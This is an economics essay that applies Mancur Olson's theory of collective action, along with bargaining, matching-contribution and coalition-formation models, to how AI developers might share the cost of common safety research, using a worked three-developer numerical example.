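# Does bargaining among AI developers change what they contribute to shared safety work?

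## What Olson said about bargaining, and how shared safety work fits his model

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They also work on making those systems safe by testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for training methods that produce the intended behaviour, and monitoring models in use. They keep some of the results private and publish others as papers, open tools, incident reports or proposed standards, which all developers can then use, including those that paid nothing. Shared safety work means safety research, testing, incident reporting or standards whose results all developers can use.

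Economists call such a thing a collective good, or public good. Once it exists, everyone in the group can use it, whether or not they paid for it. Collective goods encourage free riding, which means using the good while leaving others to pay for it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI companies in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company pays for its safety measures but cannot capture all of their benefit, so markets may supply too little safety.

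The classic account of this problem is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each would rather the others contributed. Most of the book concerns large groups, such as unions and farm lobbies, where no single member's contribution makes a visible difference. The leading AI developers are a small group, so, unlike the members of a large one, they can all bargain with each other over who will do what. Olson thought, as he wrote in a footnote, that such bargaining will usually lead to about the same result as no bargaining. If that holds for AI developers, talks and agreements among them do little to increase the amount of shared safety work.

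### Which safety work is a collective good

Olson defines a good as collective for a group if, once any member has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others. Exclusion may be possible, as long as it is more trouble than it is worth. A good can be collective for one group but not for another. Olson's example is a parade, which is free for people who live in tall buildings along the route but requires a ticket for people who have to sit in the stands.

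Both details apply to AI. A developer can quite easily keep a new safety technique secret, and while it does, the technique is not a collective good, even if it makes that developer's models much safer. Publishing the technique makes it a collective good, so the decision to publish is part of providing the good. If developers share test results only within a closed forum, the results are a collective good for the members but unavailable to everyone else. Blomquist and colleagues use the standard term "club good" for things that many can use at once but that outsiders can be excluded from using.

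Published methods and common tests are the clearest examples of shared safety work. Work that only improves one firm's product doesn't count, because that firm gets the benefit itself. If a developer tunes a filter to the quirks of its own chatbot, for example, customers trust that product more, and collective action theory isn't needed to explain why the developer should pay for the work.

Much research lies between these cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates incremental refinement from exploratory research. Its example of refinement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. Firms have repeatedly improved this technique for their own systems. Exploratory research includes methods for controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Such research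 has large upfront costs, and rivals can use much of it without paying. Trout strongly suspects that firms supply too little of it, but this is an inference from the general economics of research, not a measurement. Trout also works for a company that insures AI products, and uses the claim to argue for compulsory insurance. The distinction is still sound, and it puts exploratory research much closer to Olson's model than product refinement is.

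The simple form of Olson's model leaves out competition among contributors, which he handled separately. Shared safety work can bring in this competition because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety measures also advance what AI systems can do. A developer that publishes such work gives its rivals a better product as well as a safer technology.

### How much one member buys on its own

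Olson's model starts from a single member deciding how much of the collective good to pay for. Let T be the amount of the good, C the total cost of that amount, and V the total value of it to the group. Each member has a benefit share, F, which is the fraction of the group's total benefit that goes to that member. For AI developers F might depend on size: a company with more customers has more to lose if an accident somewhere discredits the whole industry. A member's net gain from buying T units alone is F × V − C, and it is largest where

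F × dV/dT = dC/dT.

A self-interested member keeps buying until its own share of the benefit from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. A member that gets half the benefit therefore stops when another unit would still bring the group twice what it costs, because it ignores the half that goes to others.

That rule gives the amount a member would buy if it bought any, but whether it buys any depends on the total cost and benefit. Olson says some of the good is likely to be provided if, at the best amount for some member, F exceeds C/V, the total cost divided by the group benefit, meaning that the member's own benefit exceeds the whole cost. This condition matters because the first units of a collective good tend to be expensive. Somebody has to set up an organisation, or build the testing laboratory before running the first test.

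In Olson's model, the group ends up with too little of the good, and the shortfall is worse when its largest member has a smaller share of the benefit. The burden is also uneven. Once the largest member has provided as much as it wants, the smaller ones already have more than they would have provided for themselves, so they add nothing. Olson called this a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but he disclaimed the word's moral overtones and used it only to mean a mismatch between what members contribute and what they get.

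### Three developers

The later arguments use an example with three developers, A, B and C, whose shares of the group benefit are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. T units of shared safety work bring a group benefit of 20 times the square root of T, so four times as much work brings twice the benefit. Each unit costs 1.

If A were the only buyer, it would stop at 25 units, where its half of the benefit from another unit is worth exactly 1. B alone would buy 9 units, and C alone would buy 4. If all three start by buying these amounts, they have 38 units in total, and another unit is worth less than 1 to each of them, so each has a reason to cut back. B and C cut back until they buy nothing, because even at 25 units another is worth only 0.6 to B and 0.4 to C. A then supplies all 25. This is the no-deal outcome, meaning what each party contributes when all decide independently.

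In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) describe the same outcome for two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that share a common defence. Big Atlantis provides exactly as much defence as it would alone, and Little Atlantis provides none. They add that the result is less extreme when income effects are included. A country that has already spent heavily on defence finds further spending more burdensome, while its ally, having received defence for free, is in effect richer and may buy some of its own. The three-developer example leaves out income effects, so its all-or-nothing split is more extreme than we should expect in practice.

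The three developers together do best at 100 units, where another unit brings the group exactly as much benefit as it costs. The table compares the no-deal outcome with that optimum when each developer pays in proportion to its share of the benefit.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit share (F) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| No deal, 25 units: benefit | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| No deal, 25 units: cost paid | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
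| No deal, 25 units: net gain | 25 | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| Optimum, 100 units: benefit | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Optimum, 100 units: cost paid | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Optimum, 100 units: net gain | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

With no deal, the group gets a quarter of the work it would like and forgoes 25 in net gain. A does all the work for half of the benefit, and B has a larger net gain than A. Unequal shares do raise the total amount of work, though, because with equal shares none of the three developers would want more than about 11 units.

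"Optimum" means best for the developers. These figures exclude the public's benefit from safer AI, and counting it would raise the desirable amount above 100.

The proportional split in the lower half of the table also comes from Olson. On pages 30 and 31 he shows that a voluntary group reaches the optimum only if members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as they share its benefit. Under that rule A, B and C each want 100 units. Under any other rule, at least one member's share of the cost exceeds its share of the benefit, and that member wants to stop before 100. If the three split the cost equally, for instance, C wants to stop at 36 units. Olson gives the example of a farm whose landlord and tenant divide the crop. A tenant who supplies all the labour and fertiliser but keeps only part of the harvest uses too little of both, and the landlord spends too little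 on buildings and drainage for the same reason.

So there is an arrangement that would get the group to the optimum, and Olson knew what it was. But look at who gains from it in the example. B and C end up with 30 and 20, exactly what they had when they paid nothing, and A collects the whole improvement. They have no reason to refuse such a deal and no reason to want it either. (The exact tie is an accident of these numbers. If A's share were larger than half, B and C would lose by agreeing to pay in proportion.)

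### Footnote 48

The analysis so far assumes that each developer decides alone. Olson relaxes this assumption in footnote 48 (pp. 29–30). He says bargaining is usually much less important among members seeking a collective good outside the market than among firms dealing with each other inside it. He then gives two reasons why, even when members do bargain, a disparity in bargaining power will often lead to about the same outcome as if each had decided alone.

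Olson argued that a small member has little reason to believe a large member's threats. A large member that wants a small one to contribute can only threaten to provide less itself, and it would lose more from that cut than the small member would, because it gets a larger share of the benefit. Suppose A announces that it will go down from 25 units to 16 unless B and C start contributing. The group benefit would fall from 100 to 80, with A losing 10, B losing 6 and C losing 4. On Olson's reasoning, B and C can ignore the announcement, although his comparison counts only the lost benefit and omits the 9 that A would save by providing less.

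The other reason is that a successful bargain can get less, at most, out of a small member than out of a large one. Going from 25 units to 100 is worth 50 to A, 30 to B and 20 to C, and none of them would willingly pay more than that. When A bargains with C, then, A can get at most 20 from C, while C can get up to 50 from A. Bargaining also takes executives' time, and talks may break down in bad feeling. A may decide that the possible gain does not justify the time and risk, while C will find its own possible gain large compared with them.

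Together, these two points mean that the large member cannot frighten the small ones into contributing and would gain little by trying. It keeps supplying what it would have supplied anyway, and the small members keep contributing little or nothing.

### How strong the claim is

Olson makes this argument briefly and verbally in a footnote, without a model of bargaining. He grants that the real problem is more complex and concludes that bargaining "will usually lead toward the same results". Because he says "usually", refuting him would take a regular pattern of agreements that raised contributions, not just one.

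Olson also limits the claim on pages 43 and 44 of the same book, where he discusses groups of middling size. In these groups, no member gains enough to provide the good alone, but each is important enough for the others to notice whether it contributes. Olson considers whether a member would keep contributing for fear that the others would stop if it stopped, and writes, "He might; or he might not." He calls the result indeterminate and says he sees no general solution.

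The three developers are not in that position, since A is willing to pay alone. Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged". A small change would take them out of this category. Suppose they want a joint testing laboratory that costs 60, is worth 100 to the group, and cannot be built in part. A's half of the benefit is 50, so A will not build it alone, and B and C certainly will not. Together they would gain 40. Olson holds that a group like this gets nothing without at least tacit coordination, so the no-deal outcome is zero. Footnote 48 therefore properly applies to groups where somebody would pay even without an agreement.

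Whether AI developers form a privileged group or fall in the indeterminate range probably depends on the piece of work. One company may well write up an evaluation method because it needed the method anyway. Bigger exploratory programmes, and anything like common testing infrastructure, are closer to the indeterminate range because of the large fixed costs that Trout describes. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea of a privileged group to states, arguing that a great power might enforce safety standards for its own reasons and the rest of the world would benefit. They warn that such uncoordinated action may also intensify racing between the powers, which would undo part of the benefit.

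Bargaining can cause even a privileged group to fail, an effect that footnote 48 does not mention. In note 70, on page 50, Olson imagines a group in which every member would gain by paying the full cost alone. Each might still refuse, expecting one of the others to give in first. He doubts that they would all persist in this mistake forever, but the possibility of a deal can make things worse than independent action for a while, as members wait for better terms.

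In an appendix added in 1971, Olson writes that if bargaining cost nothing, the members of a small group would have an incentive to continue until they reached the optimum. But bargaining is costly. Members hold out for better terms, and sometimes have to carry out a threat to stay believable. The group goes without enough of the good while they negotiate, and circumstances may change before they agree, so the talks may have to start again. Olson suggests that a leader or broker whom the parties trust or fear could save them time by proposing terms, such as cost shares that match benefit shares, though he does not promise that this will succeed. The appendix therefore treats delay and expense as the obstacle, which a good broker can reduce, whereas footnote 48 blamed unequal power, about which a broker can do little.

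Olson's most favourable view of bargaining is in *collective action* (2008), an entry in the second edition of *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*. In its example, two large firms in an industry gain equally from a collective good such as a government subsidy. Each firm's action plainly affects the other's profits, so both have an incentive to bargain until they reach the "group optimal" outcome. This is partly consistent with footnote 48, because two equal firms have no disparity of bargaining power. But Olson also says, without limiting the claim to equal firms, that voluntary cooperation will normally produce the collective goods members want when a group is small enough and has time to bargain. He adds that the small will still exploit the great if members' demands differ a great deal. He therefore keeps his 1965 pessimism about how the burden is shared, but has largely dropped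 his pessimism about how much the group provides.

That is possible because the claim in footnote 48 treats two "results" as one. Bargaining is supposed to lead back to a total contribution that is too small and a burden that falls on the largest member, but one can occur without the other.

Bargaining can increase the total amount of safety work. Under a deal for 100 units in which A pays 75, B pays 25 and C pays nothing, A is exactly as well off as with no deal, B gains 5 and C gains 20. The deal quadruples the amount of safety work, but A still pays three quarters of the cost for half of the benefit.

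Bargaining can change who pays for shared safety work without changing how much gets done. If B agrees to cover 5 of the 25 units that A was buying anyway, A's burden falls by a fifth, but the total amount of shared safety work stays the same.

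## Theory: what threats and binding deals do to contributions

If A carries out its threat to cut its contribution from 25 units to 16, B loses 6 and C loses 4, but A loses only 1 after counting what it saves by contributing less. Olson dismissed such threats from large members because the cut would hurt the member making it most, which isn't true for these three developers.

The gap is even wider for small cuts. A stopped at 25 units because the next unit was worth exactly what it cost, so A loses almost nothing on balance by giving up the last one. Cutting from 25 to 24 leaves A worse off by about 0.01 and B by about 0.6, roughly sixty times as much.

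His conclusion still holds in a single round, but for a different reason. Suppose A has cut to 16 and B and C still refuse to pay. At 16 units, another unit is worth 1.25 to A and costs 1, so A gains by adding units until it is back to 25. B and C can foresee this, so they ignore the threat.

Suppose A binds itself to contributing nothing, for instance by disbanding the team that does the work. B then buys the 9 units it would want on its own, and C uses them for free. A gets a benefit of 30 at no cost, compared with the 25 it netted when it paid for everything. B's net gain falls from 30 to 9, C's falls from 20 to 12, and the total amount of work falls from 25 units to 9. A believable threat from the largest developer can therefore change the outcome a great deal, but by reducing the work and shifting the cost to a smaller developer.

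### Repeated dealings

Developers decide how much to contribute every year, so a threat that isn't worth carrying out for one year's payoff may be worth carrying out for its effect on later years. Suppose A demands that B pay for 3 of the 25 units each year, and threatens to drop to 16 if B refuses. Carrying out the threat for one year leaves A worse off by 1. If B then gives in, A saves 3 every year afterwards. B would rather pay 3 than lose 6, so it has a reason to give in if it believes the threat.

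But B can build a reputation too. If it goes through a year at 16 units without paying, A may conclude that threats do not work on it. Theory does not settle which of them gives in. Guttman (1982) observed in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* that models of repeated dealings typically have infinitely many possible outcomes, from the best one for the group to no cooperation at all. Even if A wins, the developers still have only 25 units, because the threat has moved some of the cost from A to B without adding any work.

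### Offers to match

*Understanding Collective Action* (Guttman, 1978) studies offers instead of threats. Each party first announces a matching rate, the amount it will add for every unit another party contributes. Each then decides how much to contribute, knowing that the others will match it at the rates they announced. Because of the matches, a party has to contribute less itself for each unit added to the total. With identical parties and perfect information, the model predicts that the group provides the optimal amount without coercion.

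Suppose B, which has been paying nothing, offers to add 0.1 units for each unit A pays for. A unit now costs A about 0.91, and at that price A wants 30.25 units in total. A pays for 27.5 of them and B for 2.75. A's net gain rises from 25 to 27.5, B's from 30 to 30.25 and C's from 20 to 22. B cannot do better with any other rate, because at higher rates its payments grow faster than its benefit. So B has a slight reason to start contributing, and the total goes up by about a fifth.

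If all three make matching offers, the total can reach 100. Each unit that A pays for has to bring another 0.6 from B and 0.4 from C. Payments by B and C have to be matched in the same proportions, so that any payment is split 50:30:20. A unit then costs A 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, and at those prices all three want exactly 100 units. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) describes how later economists extended Guttman's result to any number of parties and found that it produces Lindahl shares, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. Each party pays a price per unit equal to its own benefit from the last unit. These are the same proportional costs of 50, 30 and 20 that Olson recommended, and they leave B and C no better off than with no deal.

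Matching can even harm the party that receives the offer. If only A can make a binding offer, and makes it to B alone, A's best rate is about 1.17 units for each unit B pays for. B then pays for 19.5 units and A adds 22.75, for a total of 42.25. A's net gain rises from 25 to 42.25, while B's falls from 30 to 19.5. B would prefer to pay nothing and let A buy 25 units as before. But with A's offer in place, each unit B paid for would bring 2.17 units of work, worth 1.3 to B, so B would start paying even if A bought the 25 units. Boadway and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of two countries that both contribute at the start. When only one country can commit to a matching rate, it gains, and the other ends up worse off than if neither could commit.

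Liu (2014), in *Pareto Improvements under Matching Mechanisms in a Public Good Economy*, was more pessimistic about groups like this one. In Liu's model, two parties that both contribute at the start can always find small matching rates that benefit both, but if only one contributes at the start, no such rates exist. The result differs from the example above because in Liu's main model, a party paying alone prefers to spend the same sum whatever the price, so matching its contributions adds only what the matching party pays for. Developer A in the example spends more when the price falls, and this extra spending makes B's offer worthwhile. How well matching would work among real developers therefore depends on how strongly the largest one would respond to a subsidy.

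A party that promises to match another's contribution is tempted to break the promise once the other has contributed. Guttman relies on repetition to prevent this, because a party that cheats gains only once and nobody believes its next offer. His model also requires the parties to know a great deal, including how much of the good each of them would want at every price. The outcome falls short of the optimum when spending on the good takes up a noticeable part of a party's budget, or when the good is only partly shared. His example of partial sharing is close to safety research. A firm may value a unit of its own research at a dollar, while its rivals, who get the results late and incompletely, value it at 50 cents.

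### Conditional offers

A party can also offer to contribute a fixed amount if the others contribute at least a specified amount. In the two-country model of Boadway and colleagues, one binding offer of this kind is enough to reach the efficient level of contributions. What would happen after a refusal affects only how the two countries split the gain.

Suppose A offers to pay for 50 units if B pays for 30 and C for 20. If a refusal leads back to the no-deal outcome, B and C are just willing to accept, and A keeps the whole gain of 25. If A can also bind itself to pay nothing after a refusal, B would net only 9 by refusing and buying alone, and C would get 12 from B's work. A could therefore demand up to 51 from B and 28 from C, and pay 21 itself for half of the benefit.

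This would be exploitation of the small by the great, the reverse of what Olson predicted. His prediction therefore depends on the large member being unable to commit to contributing nothing. That is often a fair assumption for AI developers, since a company that needs safety research for its own models can hardly commit to doing none. The assumption is weaker for work that the company does mainly to benefit the industry, such as drafting common standards.

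### A binding agreement among all three

So far one party has made an offer and the others have responded. If all three can instead sign an enforceable contract, the standard starting point is the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of statements of the theorem, many of them inconsistent, and worked out one that is logically valid. In that version, if the parties are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will use resources efficiently however the law first assigns the rights. They will also reach the same allocation in every case, provided that their wealth does not affect how much they want the good or limit what they can bid for it.

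The developers do not start with legal rights they can trade, but the same reasoning applies. Moving from 25 units to 100 would gain them another 25 between them. With free bargaining and enforceable contracts, rational developers would agree to that move. The target is 100 units whoever pays, because the example measures everything in money and leaves out income effects.

Coase did not think the real world worked this way. According to Medema, he used costless negotiation as a convenient fiction to expose a flaw in the economic theory of the time, and spent about two-thirds of his 1960 article on a different approach that accounted for the cost of coordination. Olson's later view, that costly bargaining keeps small groups from the optimum, is much closer to Coase's own view than the theorem is.

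The theorem also leaves open how the parties divide the gain. The usual answer is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Nash started from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, for example that it wastes no joint gain and treats identically placed parties alike. They lead to the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get if talks failed. If we write the developers' net gains as a, b and c, they maximise

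(a − 25) × (b − 30) × (c − 20), where a + b + c = 100.

Since the developers can shift cost among themselves one for one, the solution is to split the extra 25 equally, leaving each 8.3 better off than with no deal. The table compares this with the other outcomes. The last row assumes that A can bind itself to pay nothing if the talks fail.

| | Units | A pays | B pays | C pays | A nets | B nets | C nets |
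|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Lindahl shares | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Equal split of the gain | 100 | 66.7 | 21.7 | 11.7 | 33.3 | 38.3 | 28.3 |
| Equal split, A able to withhold everything | 100 | 53.7 | 34.7 | 11.7 | 46.3 | 25.3 | 28.3 |

Under the equal split, bargaining quadruples the amount of work, so Olson's claim is badly wrong about the total. It is much closer to right about how the burden is shared. A still bears two-thirds of the cost for half of the benefit, because B and C already get 25 units without contributing and can hold out for a deal that leaves them better off. Even when A can threaten to withhold everything, it bears slightly more than its share. Looking only at how the cost is divided would therefore miss the large increase in total work.

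Nash's solution assumes that the parties know each other's gains and that the deal is binding. With three parties, it also assumes that all must agree, so A and B cannot sign a separate deal and leave C to use the results for free.

### Paying each other to contribute

Developers could also pay each other directly. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) sets out rules for such payments, called the compensation mechanism. With two parties, B names the subsidy A receives for each unit A supplies, and A names the rate B pays per unit. A pays a penalty if the two numbers differ. The same rules apply to B's units, with the roles reversed.

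If the rate B pays A is lower than B's benefit from another unit, B wants A to do more and raises the subsidy. If the rate is higher, B lowers it. A and B can settle only where the rate equals B's benefit from another unit. When all three developers follow the same rules, they end up at 100 units. For example, A could do all the work and receive 30 from B and 20 from C.

These are Lindahl shares again. Varian's rules guarantee each party at least what it would have if nobody supplied the good, but B and C already do better than that by free riding, so they gain nothing from taking part and might prefer to stay away from the talks. Somebody must also enforce the payments and penalties, and each party has to know how much its actions help or harm the others. Varian shows that less informed parties can still reach the same outcome by adjusting their numbers step by step, but this requires many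 rounds under stable conditions.

The rules matter because letting the parties design payments freely does not always lead to an efficient outcome, even with complete information and costless contracts. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, 2005) reaches this result in a model where the parties can make any binding promise of payment, conditional on what anyone does.

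This can happen with two developers who each get half of the benefit. Together they could net 100 by buying 100 units. Suppose the first promises to pay the second a ruinous sum if the first ever contributes anything. The second then knows that it would be contributing alone, and the best it can do is buy 25 units and net 25. The first can therefore offer it slightly more than 25 to supply all 100 units, and keep almost 75. But the second can do the same, and either can cancel the other's promises by promising the same money back. Neither will settle for much less than 75, and there is only 100 to share.

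Jackson and Wilkie found that with three or more parties, an efficient outcome can be stable again, but so can the no-deal outcome. This is a reason for AI developers to all sign one contract rather than make separate promises.

### What developers can enforce and what they know

AI developers meet some of these assumptions. They are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they can read whatever the others publish. If competition law permitted it, courts could enforce a contract to pay fixed sums into a joint testing laboratory, much as they enforce other commercial contracts. A promise to do a certain amount of safety research is much harder to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily measure research effort and a developer could relabel work it was doing for its own products anyway. Binding deals and matching offers are therefore more realistic for money than for research inside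 the companies.

If courts cannot enforce a deal, the developers have to enforce it themselves by ending it when one of them cheats. Suppose they renew the equal split from the table every year. If A stops paying, it can still use the 33.3 units that B and C fund, and is 24.4 better off that year. The deal then collapses, and A is 8.3 worse off in every later year. Cheating is not worthwhile for A if it values each year at about 75% or more of the year before. The figure is about 64% for B and 53% for C, so A, the largest contributor, is the most tempted to cheat. A "year" here means the time the others need to notice the cheating, which may be long for research inside a company. A developer that expects the industry to look completely different by then has less reason to keep the deal.

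Private information is probably the harder problem. Each developer knows roughly what shared safety work is worth to itself, but the others have to guess, and a developer that admits to valuing it highly gives them a reason to demand a larger contribution. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, identified a wide class of settings in which such private information makes fully efficient bargaining impossible, however the parties design the talks.

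For example, two developers consider a joint laboratory that costs 55. Each values it at either 40 or 20, with equal probability, and only that developer knows which. The laboratory is worth building unless both values are 20, so they should build it three times out of four, at an expected cost of 41.25.

A developer with the low value will pay at most 20 when they build the laboratory. They build it if the other developer has the high value, which happens half the time, so the low-value developer pays at most 10 on average. A developer with the high value could pretend to have the low one. It would then get the laboratory half the time and pay 20 for something worth 40, an average gain of 10. The deal must leave it at least that much for telling the truth, so it pays at most 30 on average. Across high and low values, each developer therefore contributes at most 20 on average. Together they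 raise at most 40, which is less than 41.25.

Therefore, no voluntary deal between the two can ensure that the laboratory is built whenever it is worth building. They can still build it in some of those cases, so private information makes bargaining less effective but not useless. Segal and Whinston measure the problem by the subsidy that an outsider, such as a government or foundation, would have to add to make bargaining fully efficient. Here that subsidy would average 1.25, about 3% of the cost.

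## Theory: who joins when joining is voluntary

Under the equal split, C nets 28.3 instead of the 20 it gets with no deal. But C could also stay out and let A and B make their own deal. A and B receive 80% of the group benefit, so together they want 64 units. C would then net 32 without contributing anything, which is better than joining.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that economists had overlooked the choice of whether to bargain at all. An agreement is fully voluntary only if the parties can also refuse to negotiate, so Dixit and Olson described bargaining as a game with two stages. In the first stage, each party decides independently whether to take part, and in the second, the participants bargain with each other. The Coase theorem can therefore hold among the participants but fail for the whole group, which includes those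 who stayed out.

### Why C stays out

The table gives the result for each set of participants, assuming that they split their gain equally and that a developer outside the talks can still fund work on its own.

| Who takes part | Units | A nets | B nets | C nets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only one developer | 25 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| A and C | 49 | 27 | 42 | 22 | 91 |
| A and B | 64 | 29.5 | 34.5 | 32 | 96 |
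| All three | 100 | 33.3 | 38.3 | 28.3 | 100 |

(B and C gain nothing from a deal without A, because together they want only the 25 units that A already buys.)

A and B are each 4.5 better off with their two-party deal than with no deal, so they go ahead without C. Bargaining raises work from 25 units to 64, far more than we would expect from footnote 48, but not to 100. The two-party deal still captures 21 of the 25 in net gain available to the developers, because the last units are worth little more to them than they cost.

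B also does better by staying out if A and C take part, netting 42 instead of the 38.3 it would get by joining. So there are two stable outcomes, one where B joins A and one where C does, and B and C each want the other to join. If neither joins, A buys its 25 units alone. B and C may also be unsure what the other will do, which game theorists model by letting each choose at random. In that equilibrium, B joins about 35% of the time and C about 55%. The amount of work averages 54 units, and there is no deal nearly 30% of the time.

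C stays out because joining weakens its bargaining position. If it joins, its fallback is the no-deal outcome, where it nets 20, but if it stays out, it gets 32 without contributing. A and B could promise C slightly more than 32 for joining and still gain, since moving from 64 units to 100 gains the group another 4. But C would have to join the talks to get that promise, and in this game it must decide whether to join before anyone makes an offer.

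A isn't tempted to stay out, because everyone knows that it would buy 25 units anyway. This assumes that outsiders remain free to contribute. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, explain that in Dixit and Olson's model a party that stays out commits itself to contributing nothing. If A could make that commitment, B and C would buy 25 units between them and A would net 50. But the commitment is no easier for A to make by staying out than as a threat, so the table's assumption seems better for most safety work.

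### From no laboratory to full efficiency

Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. An all-or-nothing project shows how a single game can have such a range. Suppose three identical developers consider a laboratory that costs 60 and is worth 40 to each. If two split the cost, they gain 10 each. If all three split it, they gain 20 each. A developer that stays out while the other two build it gains 40.

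If exactly two take part, neither will leave, because the other would not build the laboratory alone, and the third has no reason to join. This outcome is efficient. But if nobody takes part, nobody gains by joining alone, and there is no laboratory. In another equilibrium, all three choose at random, each taking part half the time, and they build the laboratory half the time.

Ellingsen and Paltseva summarise Dixit and Olson's view as follows: the efficient outcome is only one of many, and not particularly likely. They also mention the obvious objection that it's unclear why the parties could not coordinate on it. Three companies whose executives talk regularly could presumably agree on which two will contribute, though each would prefer to be the one that doesn't.

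According to Dixit and Olson, even very small transaction costs undo the efficient equilibrium. This can happen when waiting for one more contributor saves the others very little. Suppose 20 parties are to share a cost of 100, and one of them does not turn up. If the other 19 adjourn until it does, they each pay 5 instead of 5.26. If another meeting costs them more than 0.26 each, they will go ahead without the absentee, and any of the 20 can count on this and stay away. In the laboratory example, however, bringing in the third developer saves the other two 10 each. They would accept quite a few extra meetings to save that much, so this problem is weaker for a handful of AI developers than for a large group.

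Dixit and Olson also outlined a kind of coercion that restores efficiency. For AI developers, the natural equivalent would be a law requiring them to take part.

### Two parties and more than two

Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016), model contract negotiations in which two parties always reach an efficient outcome, even when participation is voluntary. With three or more parties, voluntary participation can prevent an efficient outcome. They exclude equilibria in which the parties fail to coordinate, so the inefficiency comes from parties that deliberately stay out of the negotiations.

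If one of two parties stays out of a negotiation, the other has nobody to sign with, so there is no agreement to exploit. With three parties, one can stay out and exploit the agreement that the other two sign. Models of AI development with only two firms, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), therefore leave this problem out.

Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, retells one of Ellingsen and Paltseva's examples. Four parties have equal budgets, and each dollar contributed is worth 40 cents to each of the four. Nobody contributes without a contract. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 1.6 times its budget. If one stays out and the other three contribute everything, those three end up with 1.2 times their budgets and the outsider with 2.2 times. So one party stays out, and the group gets three quarters of the possible gain.

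Better negotiating rules do not always remove the problem. Economists have studied procedures that treat all participants alike and produce efficient outcomes among them, but there are still cases where some parties do better by staying out.

### Self-enforcing treaties

Much of this theory comes from the study of environmental treaties, since no authority can force a country to sign one or stay in it. In the standard model, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) explains it, the signatories choose what is best for them as a group, and every other country chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is self-enforcing if no signatory gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

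This condition can be very restrictive. In a version of the running example where N identical developers share the benefit equally, a coalition (a group that acts jointly) of k developers buys (10k/N)² units of safety work, and nobody else buys any. Each member then nets k × 100/N², and each outsider nets twice that. A member that leaves therefore goes from k × 100/N² to 2(k − 1) × 100/N², which is a gain whenever k is more than 2. So no coalition larger than two is stable, however many developers there are.

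With three identical developers, a coalition of two raises the amount of work from about 11 units to 44, where the optimum is 100. With ten developers, it raises the amount from 1 unit to 4. The larger group has more to gain from cooperation, but the coalition achieves almost none of that gain.

FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* reached a similar conclusion about treaties. Large groups of countries can sustain cooperation only if they gain little from it, while small groups should be able to gain a good deal, although this isn't assured. The study's example of success is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had four members. The leading AI developers are closer to that case than to a global climate treaty.

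In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), countries join one at a time. If they can leave at no cost, the process again never settles on a coalition of more than two members.

But the small coalition sizes depend partly on the formulas economists choose. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, pointed out that the consensus on small coalitions rested on particular examples. They used a general model and found conditions under which stable coalitions can be large. The square-root benefit used here shows that the problem can be severe, but another benefit curve could give a different coalition size.

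A less demanding agreement may also attract more members, because each gains less by leaving. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2021) compared broad, shallow and short-lived agreements with narrow, deep and long-lived ones, and found that the broad agreements produced higher welfare. For AI developers, this favours a modest commitment that everyone accepts, such as common incident reporting, over an ambitious research fund with two members.

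### Requiring everyone to sign

Treaties often contain a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only if a stated number of parties join. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed at least 55 ratifications. If the developers' agreement requires all three signatures, C can no longer stay out and benefit from a deal between A and B. C signs because it gets 28.3 with the agreement and 20 without it, and B signs because it gets 38.3 with the agreement and 30 without it. In the model of McEvoy and colleagues (2015), the parties vote for a clause that requires the efficient number of members, and that many then join.

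The clause works only if C believes it. Suppose C refuses to sign anyway. A and B can now let the agreement lapse, which leaves them with 25 and 30, or write a new one without C, which gives them 29.5 and 34.5. They prefer the new agreement. C can foresee this, so it refuses, and the three developers are back at 64 units.

Ryusuke Shinohara, an economist at Hosei University, found the same weakness in a model of environmental treaties. In a 2023 project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, Shinohara reports that minimum participation clauses do not increase membership if the parties can renegotiate after too few join. In earlier models, these clauses had reduced free riding.

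A and B would therefore have to bind themselves not to proceed without C. They could do this by agreeing to pay a penalty to an outsider, such as a charity, if they break the commitment. The outsider would have no reason to waive the penalty, whereas A and B could both agree to waive one they owed each other. If C then gives in, A and B each gain 3.8 compared with their two-party deal, but if C still refuses, each loses 4.5.

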